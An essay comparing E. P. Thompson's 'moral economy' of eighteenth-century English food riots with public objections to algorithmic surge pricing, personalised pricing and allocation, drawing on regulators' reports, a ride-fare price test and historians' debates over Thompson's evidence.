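# Thompson's moral economy of the crowd and the public's limits on AI pricing and allocation

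## What is being compared: food riots, AI pricing and algorithmic allocation

"Moral economy" is the historian E. P. Thompson's term for a community's shared view of the duties that sellers, buyers and authorities owe one another in the supply of necessities. Thompson set out the idea in 1971 to explain why people in eighteenth-century England rioted over food, and why their riots were so often orderly. It may also help explain why people who put up with air fares that change as the departure date nears can get angry when an app charges them more than their neighbour.

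In one of the many cases in Thompson's *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century* (1971), lace-workers in Honiton, Devon, took corn from the farmers in 1766, sold it in the market at the popular price, and brought the farmers the money and the sacks.

In March and April 2026, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports had groups of volunteers check the prices of 30 rides on Uber and Lyft, with each group pricing the same ride at almost the same time. The median gap between the highest and lowest price for a ride was 42.4 per cent (Consumer Reports, 2026). The organisation sent the results to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, with a petition that 32,330 people had signed. Uber and Lyft deny that they personalise base fares.

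The lace-workers and the petitioners both held that a price could be wrong even though somebody would pay it. But the lace-workers sold in an open market, where anyone could see what a neighbour paid, and they enforced the price themselves. A rider sees only the price on their own screen, and it took an organised test to discover that there was anything to object to. By Thompson's account, bread could also take more than half of a labouring family's weekly budget in years of high prices, and few people depend that much on a hired car.

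### What Thompson meant by a moral economy

Thompson argued against what he called the "spasmodic" view of popular history, which treats a riot as little more than a reflex when harvests fail and people go hungry. He granted that hunger and soaring prices set riots off, but he asked what hungry people then do, and why. The central action in the riots he studied was "setting the price". The crowd had food sold at a price it thought fair and gave the money to the food's owner, when plain theft would have been the obvious course.

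Thompson's explanation was that people agreed on which practices in selling, milling and baking were legitimate. This agreement rested on an older view that each party in the community, such as a farmer or a miller, had a proper function and could fail in it. He wrote that violations of these assumptions, "quite as much as actual deprivation", usually prompted direct action.

Anger at a high price is not enough to meet this definition. A rider who pays $42 and wishes the fare were $30 wants a lower price, as any shopper would. Suppose a rider pays $30, learns that the next passenger paid $42 for the same trip, and objects on that passenger's behalf. This rider is closer to Thompson's crowd, because the complaint is about how a seller ought to treat people. But a moral economy also requires the rider's neighbours to agree.

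### How a pricing system reaches a price

An automated pricing system runs in a loop that starts with data. Staff at the FTC (2025) examined documents from six firms that supply or advise on pricing tools, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. The price-targeting tools use data on market conditions and consumers' behaviour, at very different levels of detail. A tool might use total sales of eggs to set prices for a group of shops, or it might use one person's browsing and purchases. The staff give the example of a shopper who picks fast delivery for infant formula, from which a retailer could infer a rushed parent who minds the price less. Airlines and hotels can do a good deal of their pricing without personal data. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *Update: dynamic pricing* (2025), lists the usual inputs as current bookings, remaining capacity and the time left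 before the date of travel or stay.

The two main things the system can estimate from the data are demand and willingness to pay. Demand, usually written D(*p*), is how many people would buy at each possible price *p*. Willingness to pay is the most that a particular person would give. Nobody can observe this directly, so a system can instead estimate the probability that the person, given their record, will buy at price *p*.

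The seller then uses the estimate to set a price. In the textbook version, a seller whose cost per item is *c* chooses the price *p* that maximizes (*p* − *c*) × D(*p*), the profit on each sale times the number of sales. For a single shopper, the probability of a purchase replaces D(*p*). If stock is fixed, the seller also needs a price at which demand does not exceed the stock. Real systems add other constraints. Some firms cap the price or have a person step in when it rises too steeply, and most of the businesses that the CMA spoke to kept at least some manual oversight. The FTC's staff found that some tools recommend new prices monthly and others minute by minute.

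In the last step, the shopper buys or leaves, and the seller records the response through browser cookies or tracking code in an app and uses it to correct the estimate. A person's response to a promotion in a shop can influence the discount they later see on their phone. Some prices are therefore partly experiments to find out what people will do. Instacart, a grocery-delivery company, ran such experiments until Consumer Reports tested them and the company ended the programme.

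### Surge pricing, personalised pricing and algorithmic allocation

A hypothetical shop has 40 umbrellas to sell in the afternoon and 40 more for the evening. At 3 p.m. the sky is clear, 40 people want an umbrella at $10, and they all buy one at that price. By 5 p.m. it is raining, and 55 people would pay $10 but only 40 would pay $12. The shop charges everybody $12, so it has enough umbrellas for everyone willing to pay that price.

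That is surge pricing, which means raising a price for all buyers at a given place and time when demand outruns supply. It is one form of dynamic pricing. The CMA concedes that dynamic pricing has no agreed definition, but uses the term for prices that a firm adjusts rapidly and frequently as demand changes. The sale of Oasis tickets did not fit that definition, because Ticketmaster released some standing tickets at one price and, once those had sold out, released the rest at a much higher one. The prices did not move with demand. The standard example of surge pricing is Uber raising fares at rush hour, when riders outnumber the available drivers. A higher fare may also bring more drivers onto the road, whereas charging $12 for umbrellas does not increase the supply of umbrellas by five o'clock.

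A shop can also charge two shoppers different prices for the umbrella at the same moment. It paid $6 for each umbrella and is choosing between $10 and $12. From the first shopper's record, it estimates a 90 per cent chance of a sale at $10 and a 50 per cent chance at $12, so the expected profit is $3.60 at the lower price and $3.00 at the higher. The second shopper rarely compares prices, and the estimates are 95 and 90 per cent, so the expected profit is $3.80 at the lower price and $5.40 at the higher. The shop therefore offers the umbrella to the first shopper at $10 and to the second at $12.

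This is personalised pricing, which uses data about buyers to offer them different prices for the same thing. Critics call it surveillance pricing, a term also used in many laws. In its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), the FTC distinguishes it from price changes caused by market-wide supply and demand, and from insurance and credit, where the price has to reflect each customer's risk. The FTC's hypothetical examples illustrate what people fear: a grocer charging more for milk because the data show several children in the household, or a hotel charging more because a guest is travelling to a funeral. In theory, a monopolist with perfect information would charge each person the most they would pay, and buyers would gain nothing from the exchange. Actual sellers know less and usually have competitors. Some buyers, like the first umbrella shopper,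 may also pay less than they would under a single price.

Algorithmic allocation uses a computed rule, rather than a price, to decide who receives a scarce good, place or grade. In the third variant of the umbrella example, the price stays at $10, but two people want the last umbrella. The shop chooses between them with a formula, perhaps one that favours the older account or the longer walk home. When the rule allocates something nobody could lawfully buy, such as a school place or an exam mark, the complaint cannot be about money. Allocation can also overlap with personalised pricing. The FTC staff describe a pharmacy that might withhold a promotion from its regular customers, who would probably buy anyway, and send discount codes to customers it risks losing. Its regulars would then pay more because of how it allocated the discounts.

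The umbrella cases are easy to tell apart in theory but hard to tell apart from outside the company. In the ride test, the volunteers' checks generally fell within six minutes of one another, many of them within the same minute. Uber replied that its prices change "nearly every second", so truly simultaneous requests were impossible. Fast surge pricing could therefore explain some of the gap, and discounts could explain more, since nearly half of the prices came with an advertised saving. Still, a median gap of 42.4 per cent is a lot for a few minutes of changing traffic to explain, and Consumer Reports doubts that market forces alone were responsible. The test establishes that people saw different prices, but not that their personal data caused the difference.

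In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Lyft, Delta and Walmart, to document the inputs and tools they use to set prices and, in some cases, gig workers' pay. The inquiry is a study and does not imply a finding that anyone broke the law (James 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Several of the companies deny personalizing prices. Delta says it has never used, is not testing and does not plan any fare that targets customers individually based on personal data (Durbin 2026, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*).

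### Where machine learning comes in

In machine learning, a program fits its estimates to past data instead of following a handwritten rule. It best suits pricing for individual shoppers, because no one could write a rule by hand that weighs thousands of shoppers' clicks and purchases. The FTC's staff attribute pricing tailored to detailed consumer characteristics to advances in machine learning, along with cheaper computing and outside suppliers. ABC News (2026) reported in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* that retailers and restaurant chains also use AI tools to predict how customers in general will respond to a price.

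Much contested pricing doesn't need a trained model. The Oasis ticket sale used two price tiers. Surge pricing can use a short table that converts the ratio of waiting riders to free drivers into a price multiplier, though a firm may use a trained model to forecast both numbers. Electronic shelf labels, which many shoppers distrust, only display prices, and retailers typically update them on a regular schedule, often weekly. An allocation formula may be a one-page points score or a trained model that its own operators struggle to explain.

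Personalised pricing can be technically simple. In another of the FTC's examples, a retailer charges more on its website when data show that the shopper is already in one of its shops or car parks. One line of code could do that, so whether a seller treats people unfairly cannot depend on whether its software counts as AI. AI increases the number of facts about a person that can affect a price and makes it harder to tell which of them did.

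### What people accept and what is right

Two senses of "legitimate" are easily confused in this subject. A practice has descriptive legitimacy when people accept it as rightful, and normative legitimacy when it is rightful. Thompson made a descriptive claim. He found in almost every crowd action a belief that the participants were defending traditional rights or customs, generally with the wider community's support. A historian can show this from letters and court papers, but such records cannot settle whether a farmer did wrong by holding out for a better price.

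Either can exist without the other. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst whom Marketplace interviewed for *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), thinks that consumers accept fluctuating prices for flights and rides because seats and cars are limited, but resist them in shops, where goods are plentiful. Even if people accept dynamic pricing for the reason he gives, the CMA has grounds for its concern that people on low incomes or with weak digital skills may systematically pay more under it.

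Public rejection of a practice can be just as poor a guide to whether it wrongs anyone. Social media posts have falsely implied that the electronic labels Walmart plans for its American shops scan customers' faces or phones to set individual prices. The resulting suspicion lowers the labels' descriptive legitimacy, but it isn't evidence that they wrong anyone.

### The three questions

There are signs that the public shares a view of fair dealing in these markets. Legislators in at least 30 US states considered pricing bills in 2026, and the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a ban on surveillance pricing (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). But votes like these could also come from general irritation at the cost of living. The FTC's case rests on shoppers' reasonable expectation that they will see the same price as anyone else at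 the same place and time. That expectation may be only a habit, so it doesn't show that the public believes sellers have a duty, as Thompson's crowd did.

The returned sacks at Honiton are good evidence of such a view because keeping them would have been easier. The behaviour of modern buyers is weaker evidence. Someone who takes a $42 ride home in the rain may not think the price fair, and someone who never learns of the $30 fare has no occasion to protest, so their silence cannot count as consent.

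If there is a shared view, deciding whether it should bind the companies and public bodies that deploy AI takes an argument from what people accept to what is right. It also takes a rule exact enough for an engineer to follow. "The same price for everyone at the same place and time" is not exact enough, because it leaves open whether a student discount breaks the rule and how many seconds apart two requests can be and still count as the same time.

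## Thompson's evidence from the food riots

Before Thompson, most historians who wrote about English food riots thought hunger explained them. T. S. Ashton and Julia Sykes, in their history of coal mining, called the miners' riots "rebellions of the belly". The economist W. W. Rostow combined food prices and unemployment in a "social tension chart" meant to track disturbances. Thompson objected, in *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century*, that historians with a chart like Rostow's are tempted to end their enquiry just where it becomes interesting.

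In a footnote, Thompson cites a 1727 report by the magistrates of Falmouth, in Cornwall, that tin-miners had broken into granaries and plundered the corn, a word that then covered grain of every kind. The miners said the county was short of corn. The magistrates doubted it, since most of those who carried corn off had given it away or sold it at a quarter of the price. A modern historian whom Thompson quotes still described the miners as plunderers. Thompson took the sales as evidence that the miners were not simply stealing out of hunger, because people who do that do not usually sell what they take.

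Thompson called the rioters' belief in their traditional rights a "legitimizing notion". Sometimes the local authorities half agreed with it and gave the crowd some licence. More often, Thompson thought, the community agreed strongly enough to overcome fear and deference without official help.

Ten years before Thompson wrote, Rose's *Eighteenth Century Price Riots and Public Policy in England* distinguished looting and the blocking of grain shipments from riots in which the crowd fixed prices itself or made magistrates fix them. Rose traced price-fixing riots from 1693 to 1847, mostly in the West Country and the West Midlands, and found crowds fixing the price of butter, cheese, meat and even candles as well as grain. Thompson asked where people had got the idea that they were entitled to fix prices.

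### The paternalist model

Thompson's answer was an older body of statute, common law and custom, which he called the paternalist model. It was meant to bring farmers and consumers face to face. Farmers had to bring their corn in bulk to the local market, and could not sell it standing in the field or hold it back in the hope of a higher price. When a bell opened the market, the poor bought first, in small quantities, while officials checked the weights and measures. Licensed dealers could buy only after a second bell.

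Some towns still ran their markets this way late in the century. At Preston in 1795, only townspeople could buy between eight and nine in the morning. Outsiders could buy from nine, and sellers of anything but fish had to leave unsold goods on offer until one o'clock. In 1748 the market court at Manchester fined William Wyat twenty shillings for selling before the bell and announcing he would sell at any time of day he liked.

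The law also restricted dealers by banning forestalling, regrating and engrossing. Forestalling meant buying goods before they reached the open market. Regrating meant buying in a market and reselling there or nearby at a profit, and engrossing meant buying up stocks to sell again. In *Digression Concerning the Corn Trade and Corn Laws*, part of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described the penalties for engrossing corn under a statute of Edward VI. They rose from two months in prison and forfeiture of the corn's value for a first offence to the pillory, imprisonment for as long as the king chose and the loss of all the offender's goods for a third.

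Under the Assize of Bread, magistrates in London and many market towns set either the price or the weight of a loaf according to the current price of wheat, so that a baker earned a fixed allowance. The Assize did not control the price of wheat, and it did not cover millers, who could pass on any increase.

The Crown also issued emergency instructions for years of shortage, known as the Book of Orders, between about 1580 and 1630. Magistrates were to inspect the grain stored in barns, order farmers to send some to market, and see that the poor could buy it at a reasonable price. Under the Elizabethan version they could set a price for each kind of grain, while under the 1630 version they were asked to get a lower price by "earnest Perswasion".

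By the period Thompson studied, much of this was in decay. Parliament repealed the statutes against forestalling in 1772, though the chief justice, Lord Kenyon, declared during the shortage of 1795 that forestalling was still an offence at common law. Magistrates tended to forget the rules in good years and revive them in bad ones, when they mostly prosecuted small traders. J. S. Girdler, a Middlesex magistrate who campaigned against forestallers in 1796 and 1800, won convictions over gains of ten or fifteen shillings. Thompson thinks the authorities meant such prosecutions largely as a show for the poor, but the show also influenced how people saw the law. A dealer complained in 1766 that justices had the old laws printed in every newspaper and posted on every corner, and that ordinary people were learning to revere them.

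The crowd took only the parts of the paternalist model that favoured the poor and promised cheap corn. It also added the principle that people might enforce the rules themselves, which the paternalists' respect for order ruled out.

### Smith's defence of the high price

Smith's main argument for leaving the corn trade alone was that higher prices in a bad year make people eat less from the start, so the corn lasts until the next harvest. If a harvest that has to last twelve months comes in a quarter short and the price stays at its usual level, people eat at their usual rate and the corn runs out after nine months. Smith compared the merchant who raises prices in a bad year to a ship's master who puts the crew on short allowance when he sees provisions running low.

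This works even if the merchant cares about nobody's welfare. If he asks too much, he still has corn left when the next harvest arrives and has to sell it cheaply. If he asks too little, he gives up profit and the country risks famine. Smith thought that a government order to sell at a "reasonable" price would do harm, either by keeping dealers away from market or, if they came, by letting people eat the corn too fast. He compared the popular fear of forestalling to the fear of witchcraft. He accepted that a single company owning the entire crop might gain by destroying part of it, as the Dutch were said to do with spices, but he thought corn had far too many owners for that to happen.

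Thompson regarded the claim that high prices effectively rationed grain as no more than an assertion. Bread was already the cheapest way to fill a stomach, so poor people could not switch to something else when its price rose. By one contemporary account, a labourer might spend sixpence of every shilling on bread and sixpence on coarse meat and vegetables in an ordinary year, but the whole shilling on bread in a dear one. A high price would then reduce how much meat the labourer ate and leave bread consumption much the same.

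Thompson also cites the agricultural writer Arthur Young, who calculated in 1796 that the wheat crop had fallen short by less than 25 per cent while the price had risen by 81 per cent. By Young's reckoning, this gave the farming community £20 million more profit than in a normal year. If the shortfall had been the full 25 per cent and farmers had sold the whole crop at 1.81 times the usual price, they would still have taken in about 36 per cent more money than from a full harvest at the usual price.

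Those figures are good evidence about who gained from a dearth, but they weaken the rationing argument less than Thompson suggests. If people will give up almost anything before bread, the price has to rise very steeply before they eat much less of it, so a follower of Smith would expect a jump of this kind. Small growers may also have needed all of a poor crop for seed and their own meals, in which case the supply of wheat reaching the market fell further than the harvest did. Thompson wanted more research before accepting that explanation, and claimed only that the free-market model was unproven and unlikely. Modern data on ride fares and tickets allow a better test than anything in the eighteenth-century record.

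The comparison with the ship also has a weakness, because a prudent master puts the whole crew on short rations, whereas high prices hardly change what the rich eat. Smith knew this, and wrote that high prices imposed thrift on everybody, but "particularly the inferior ranks of people". Even if high prices make the corn last the year, that does not settle whether the poor should bear most of the shortage.

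The evidence on the immediate effects of riots partly supports Smith. Thompson concedes that crowds who set the price probably defeated their own purpose in the short run, since frightened farmers sometimes stayed away from market for weeks. Rose quotes a Birmingham memoir in which a crowd sold the market's potatoes at its own price and gave the money to the owners, after which nobody brought potatoes to Birmingham for a month.

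Thompson instead looked for the benefit in the threat of riot. At Sherborne in Dorset, which had no history of food riots, a crowd raided a mill in 1757 and someone left a letter threatening to pull down a farmer's barns. Before the next market day, the leading inhabitants had raised about £100. They bought wheat at ten and twelve shillings a bushel and sold it at eight to a list of poor families until the harvest. Comparing market prices before and after the riot would not reveal this subsidy.

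### Gloucestershire, 1766

Thompson's most detailed example comes from the cloth-making district of Gloucestershire, where people rose up in September 1766 after a poor harvest. His main witness is the county's sheriff, W. Dalloway, who was a clothier himself.

By Dalloway's account, the rising began on Friday 12 September, when horns brought out a crowd of weavers, labourers, apprentices and boys. They went to a mill near the town, cut open bags of flour, gave some away, carried some off and destroyed corn. *Évènement à Gloucester le 13 septembre 1766* (Chambru and Maneuvrier-Hervieu, 2021), an entry in a database of historical conflicts, records that on the Saturday a large number of weavers marched into the countryside to press farmers and force sales of wheat. Dalloway describes one such visit, in which the crowd "civilly desired" a farmer to thresh his wheat and sell it at market for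 five shillings a bushel. The farmer promised to do so and gave them some food without being asked, and they left without doing any harm.

Over the following week the crowd worked through the area's markets, mills and shops, selling flour, bread, cheese, butter and bacon at its own prices. It generally gave the money to the owners, or left it for them if they were out. Dalloway thought the rioters stole very little, and reported that they had stopped women and boys from joining them to prevent theft. They split into parties of fifty and a hundred to cover the villages. One large party called on the sheriff. They put down their cudgels, listened patiently while he lectured them on their misconduct, shouted "God Save the King", picked up the cudgels and went back to setting prices.

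Chambru and Maneuvrier-Hervieu's entry for Tetbury on 17 September records about 500 people on the road, some of whom seized a waggon of wheat and bacon to sell at their own price and were severely beaten. A large crowd returned the next day and bought all the cheese and bacon at threepence and fourpence a pound. It also made the farmers who had injured its members compensate nine of them and publish an apology in the *Gloucester Journal*. The demand for a public apology suggests that the people in the crowd did not think of themselves as thieves.

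Other incidents that week fit Thompson's account less well. The database's entry for Gloucester on 16 September describes people with clubs wrecking mills and extorting money, food and drink. At Stroud on 17 September the crowd regulated the market but also broke into shops and took shoes, a theft that is hard to explain by a grievance about provisions. Even a crowd that paid could cause heavy losses. *The Cirencester Grain Riots of 1766* (Black 1991) reprints a local newspaper report of a cheese factor, or wholesale dealer, who lost more than £200 in a day by selling at the crowd's price.

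Dalloway wrote that the rioters behaved decently where nobody opposed them and violently where somebody did. They had their own standards for what deserved violence. When someone in a house fired on them, they forced their way in and destroyed the furniture. They later let it be known that they were sorry, because the owner had been away and had not fired the shots. According to a letter that Black found, a farmer near Cirencester told a party of rioters in early October that he would sell wheat at five shillings, then refused to sell to his poor neighbours for less than six shillings and sixpence. A band of about 300 pulled his corn-ricks apart and took food, drink and money. An officer and six dragoons went after them. They thought it unsporting to use swords and guns, so they armed themselves with sticks and brought back 21 prisoners.

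The tone of these reports depends heavily on who wrote them. Black points out that the Worcester newspaper's own comments favoured the rioters, while its Cirencester correspondent plainly disliked them. Dalloway had no obvious motive to flatter people who were emptying the district's workshops, so his respect for them is stronger evidence than the newspaper's.

Crowds elsewhere were similarly careful with money. Rose reports that rioters at Birmingham in the same month seized butter priced at tenpence a pound, sold it at sevenpence and gave all the money to the dealers. The Honiton lace-workers returned the farmers' sacks as well. At Oldham in 1800, the crowd limited each buyer to two pecks, or half a bushel. Smith worried that a low price lets people use up the stock too fast, and a ration partly addresses this by preventing any one buyer from taking it all.

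### Keeping grain in the district

Rioters also tried to stop corn from leaving the district. Their principle, as Thompson reconstructs it, was that people should eat corn where it grew, especially when it was scarce. Shipments abroad caused the most anger because the government used English taxes to pay a bounty on them, so a foreigner might pay less for English corn than an English weaver did.

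Most of these crowds offered to pay. In 1773, seven or eight hundred tin-miners went to the Cornish port of Padstow and offered the dealers seventeen shillings for 24 gallons of wheat. When the dealers refused, the miners broke into the cellars and took it without paying. In 1795, quarrymen at nearby Port Isaac paid eleven shillings a bushel, which Thompson considers a reasonably high price, for barley awaiting shipment. They warned the owner that if he tried to ship the rest, they would take it without paying. In 1783, Josiah Wedgwood's pottery workers stopped two canal boats carrying flour and cheese to Manchester. Rose records that the workers sold the cargoes and gave the proceeds to the boats' masters. The authorities still hanged Stephen Barlow, one of the ringleaders.

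The free traders' best argument against stopping grain shipments was that people in Manchester needed to eat too. Thompson grants that stopping grain within England was likely to make shortages worse in other regions. A Staffordshire crowd could treat the boatmen scrupulously and still leave strangers hungry, because whatever duty it was enforcing was owed to neighbours.

The government took the demand seriously, at least on foreign trade. Rose counts 23 years between 1698 and 1800 in which the government banned grain exports for all or part of the year, and connects these bans with the riots.

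### Secret bargains and shrinking bushels

In an open market a buyer could see the corn and hear what other people paid for it. Over the eighteenth century, more and more farmers sold by sample instead. They showed a dealer a small bag of grain and agreed a price for the whole load without ever putting it on open sale. In 1733 the borough of Haslemere complained to the House of Commons that millers "secretly bought great quantities of corn by small samples". Labourers in Leeds were still complaining in 1795 that farmers brought no corn to market except the sample in their pocket.

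Some sellers struck their bargains beforehand and carted their corn to market only to avoid the legal penalty. In 1766 a man sent his agent to buy wheat at Chippenham market soon after the bell had rung. Many loads were on show, but every seller the agent approached said the wheat was sold. Thompson found that suspicion of this trick could start a riot by itself, as it did at Oxford in 1757, when a crowd seized a load of corn and shared it out. At Dorchester, according to a letter of 1772, the big farmers agreed on a price before the market opened, and many would not sell less than forty bushels at a time. The poor could not afford that much, so they had to buy from the miller on the miller's terms.

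Colliers at Burton upon Trent used the most direct remedy for this kind of secrecy in 1764, when they thought wheat at eight shillings and fourpence a bushel was too expensive. According to a source that Rose cites, they found the buyer and the seller, brought them face to face and made the seller return three shillings and fourpence on every bushel. They then cleared the market at five shillings, which they said was the London price.

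A change of measure could also hide a price rise. The Winchester bushel, the intended national standard, held eight gallons, but the local bushel held 16 gallons at Stamford and 32 at Chester. When a district adopted a smaller bushel, sellers could charge the same price for less corn. People in Hampshire complained in 1795 that they were paying as much for eight gallons as they used to pay for nine, a rise of 12.5 per cent per gallon. The man who reported this in the *Annals of Agriculture* thought they were wrong to blame the new measure, because prices were rising anyway. But he preferred the old measure because nine gallons of grain made roughly a bushel of flour, so a labourer could work out what flour ought to cost without much arithmetic. At Northiam, in Sussex, anonymous letter-writers threatened to burn farmers' corn-stacks unless the farmers brought back the old malt measure.

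In many cases crowds deliberately passed by the bakers and targeted the mills, even though the poor in many towns bought bread from bakers every day. Thompson believes the Assize gave bakers some protection by making their lawful profit public. Even Charles Smith, an advocate of free trade in corn, wanted large towns to keep it so that people could be satisfied that bakers charged no more than the magistrates thought reasonable.

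People who could not see what millers were doing could also believe false things about them. A Dr Manning alleged in the 1750s that millers ground up old bones from charnel houses and put them in the flour. The most common frauds were more ordinary, such as using alum to whiten bread or mixing spoiled flour with fresh, but rumours of bones and horse dung helped to provoke an attack on the Manchester mills in 1757. A crowd can be right that millers should not adulterate flour and still punish a miller for something he did not do.

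### From conduct to a norm

Thompson's only direct evidence of what the rioters believed was anonymous letters and a few remarks that witnesses wrote down. He had to infer the rest from the rioters' restraint, their choice of targets, the repetition of the same pattern in their actions, and the sympathy of officials.

Restraint is the most persuasive of these, but prudence could also explain it. Theft could lead to the gallows, and Thompson notes that a prosecution became very difficult once the owner had agreed to the crowd's price. That agreement could be little more than a formality. At Hadstock in Essex in 1795, forty or more women and children stopped a baker who wanted nineteen pence a loaf. They offered him ninepence, and had already started helping themselves when he accepted. Fear of the law might explain why they paid at all. It explains the sacks at Honiton much less well, and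 it cannot explain why hungry people sometimes threw corn into rivers or scattered it along the roads to punish its owner, which fed no one and added to the danger.

A repeated pattern is evidence of a tradition only if people passed it on. The crowd's usual route, from the market to the mills and then out to the farms to inspect the stocks, closely resembles the procedure in the Book of Orders. Thompson had little doubt that popular memory connected them, and pointed out that printers reissued the Orders in 1662 and 1758. But the last official version dates from 1630, and the earliest price-fixing riot that Rose could find was in 1693. Rose found only one concrete piece of evidence of how the practice spread, an allegation that a ringleader in Lancashire in 1757 had previously rioted in Nottingham. People in different towns could have hit on the same idea independently, since a hungry crowd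 with a little money has few better options. The best evidence for Thompson here is what some rioters said, such as the Oxfordshire crowd in 1693 that declared, while taking corn from dealers' waggons, that it was putting the law into execution because the magistrates had neglected to.

The choice of targets is harder to explain by opportunity. These crowds singled out a farmer who had broken his word, or a merchant who had sent sprouting grain to miners, whereas a mob that only wanted food would have gone wherever it was easiest to get. But the records may overrepresent such cases, because witnesses had more reason to write about an attack whose motive they knew than about the looting of a shop that was on the crowd's way.

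Officials' sympathy is hard to interpret because they had interests of their own. In September 1766 the Warwickshire magistrate Sir Richard Newdigate met a crowd of colliers, persuaded them to throw away their sticks and walked with them to the houses where they suspected hoarding. He let five or six of them search and talked the owners into selling the cheese the men found. He may have thought the colliers were right, but he may also have wanted them to go home, and he and two others gave them half a guinea each when they did. Thompson adds that some landowners looked down on middlemen and did not mind if popular anger fell on dealers rather than on those who collected the rents.

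Thompson assumes that the people who rioted spoke for those who stayed at home. Rose estimates that two to four hundred militants usually carried out a riot. In Gloucestershire the rioters went into workshops and forced men to join them, "willing or unwilling", so the presence of those men is poor evidence of a consensus. Later historians have disputed how far the consensus reached. However, Thompson's case is strong against the older view that hunger was enough to explain the riots. In *Customs in Common*, a collection in which he also answered his critics, Thompson (1991) added that many famine victims in Ireland and Bengal had starved without rioting.

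### Why the practice declined

In September 1800 some people in Oxford brought hampers of butter into the market, sold it at a shilling a pound and accounted for the money to the owner. The town clerk was surprised when cavalry arrived, and wrote to London that nothing else resembling a riot had happened and that the magistrates were busy pursuing forestallers. The Duke of Portland, the Home Secretary, replied that selling the butter was "a violent and unjustifiable attack on property" and that the magistrates should have arrested those responsible. The following April he rebuked the authorities in Cornwall because farmers, under some pressure from them, had agreed to supply the markets at reduced prices.

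Thompson sees Portland's letters as the end of an understanding between magistrates and crowds. Earlier magistrates often had little choice but to bargain, because troops could take two or three days to arrive and a magistrate who called them in had to go on living in the district after they left. This changed during the wars with France, when fear of invasion led the government to raise the Volunteers, part-time soldiers who were close at hand. The gentry also feared revolution, and so saw sedition in a crowd selling butter. The new political economy gave Portland a reason to refuse concessions, since he could say, and evidently believed, that forcing prices down would make the shortage worse.

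Working people were also turning to other methods. Underground unions pressed for higher wages, and in 1816 labourers in East Anglia demanded a minimum wage as well as setting prices. Wheat prices fell after the wars, and in the northern towns the fight against corn dealers gave way to a campaign against the Corn Laws, which kept foreign grain out. Rose adds that better policing made all kinds of riots rarer by the 1840s. He also thinks the Speenhamland system, under which parishes topped up poor families' incomes according to the price of bread, eased some of the desperation between 1795 and 1834.

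The practice lasted longest in Cornwall. In May 1847 miners marched into Penzance, where barley had cost sixty shillings a quarter (eight bushels) the week before. The miners and magistrates agreed on a maximum price of 42 shillings and eightpence a quarter until the harvest, for men who earned less than 55 shillings a month.

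## What historians dispute, and the conditions Thompson set on using the idea elsewhere

Thompson's essay drew objections from economists, historians of ideas and other historians of riot. Thompson answered them in "The Moral Economy Reviewed", a long chapter of *Customs in Common*, and reprinted the original essay unchanged in the same book. Several of the objections would also apply to anyone who sees a moral economy in complaints about an app's prices.

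### Whether free trade had a morality of its own

Thompson described the new economics as "disinfested of intrusive moral imperatives". A. W. Coats objected in 1972 that Adam Smith's economics rested on the moral philosophy of the Enlightenment, and that Smith had written *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. A year later Elizabeth Fox-Genovese argued that the supporters of the older economics and of the new each saw their own as moral, and that both belonged to the outlook of a ruling class. She thought Thompson romanticized the paternalists and overlooked the benefits of a market society, such as free choice and the chance to better oneself.

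Thompson replied that he had never doubted Smith's good intentions. He was contrasting two ways of arguing. People who argued the older way asked what a farmer, dealer or magistrate ought to do in a bad year. Smith's followers treated the grain trade as a mechanism and kept moral questions for their opening and closing pages. Thompson conceded that he might have made clearer how much those pages mattered to the economists. He blamed the word "moral" for much of the anger, because critics thought he meant that rioters were better people than Smith's disciples.

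This makes the claim more modest. Defenders of a high price may have moral reasons too. Someone might defend surge pricing, for instance, by arguing that it gets a car to the person who needs one most.

The historians Istvan Hont and Michael Ignatieff complained in 1983 that Thompson's contrast between moral and political economy "caricatures both positions". In their view, paternalists and economists both wanted the poor to have enough to eat but disagreed about how to achieve it. They also held that defenders of regulation had serious arguments about how markets work, and that the economists were divided among themselves. Thompson answered that he had written about crowds, not philosophers, and that the crowds had knowledgeable arguments about the markets they used.

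Hont and Ignatieff were right about the economists. Sir James Steuart wanted public granaries that would sell grain during dearths, and Diderot called putting private property above need in a famine a "cannibal principle". Smith accepted that a government might be pardoned for interfering in "cases of the most urgent necessity", but did not say what it should do then. The free-market side of Thompson's contrast therefore represents only one strict school of economists.

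If both sides wanted the poor fed, much of their quarrel was about facts. In 1971 Thompson doubted that a high price makes poor people eat less bread. By 1991 he had a stronger argument, drawn from the economist Amartya Sen's work on famines. A high price attracts food to a district only if people there have the money to pay it. In a dearth people spend what they have on bread, so shoemakers, weavers and barbers lose their customers and cannot pay the high price either. Merchants may then send food out of the district to people who can pay, as they did from Ireland in the 1840s.

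The historian Douglas Hay estimated that in a hard year perhaps 20 per cent of the English population could not have bought enough bread without help, even if they had bought nothing else. In a very hard year the share could be 45 per cent.

### Hunger, prices and the quiet places

John Stevenson complained that Thompson's essay explained almost nothing about why some places rioted repeatedly while others rarely did. Thompson replied that this was not his subject, and that studies of prices and of expectations could complement each other. That answers the charge of neglect, but if poor people in two towns held the same view of fair dealing and only one town rioted, their view cannot explain the difference.

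In his 1976 article "Were 'Hunger' Rioters Really Hungry?", Dale Williams took the moral economy to be a replacement for economic explanations. In 1984 he added that the rioters of 1766 themselves took part in a capitalist market. Thompson repeated that hunger does not explain how people respond to it, and found support in Williams's own doctoral thesis. The thesis described cloth workers regulating markets with unusual discipline in 1766, and had an appendix of anonymous letters threatening hoarders and people who sold by sample.

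People could take part in a market without approving of every bargain in it. Cornish tinners and Gloucestershire weavers could not have lived for a week without buying and selling, but they wanted an open market, where small producers competed in public and large dealers could not settle prices in the back parlours of inns.

Roger Wells, whose *Wretched Faces* (1988) is a very detailed study of the shortages of the 1790s, made the more practical objection that crowds who fixed prices and stopped shipments drove supplies away, and that the empty markets then set off more riots. Thompson granted part of this. In the summer of 1795, crowds blocked so much grain on roads and waterways that Birmingham, Nottingham and Leicester could have run out, although they did not.

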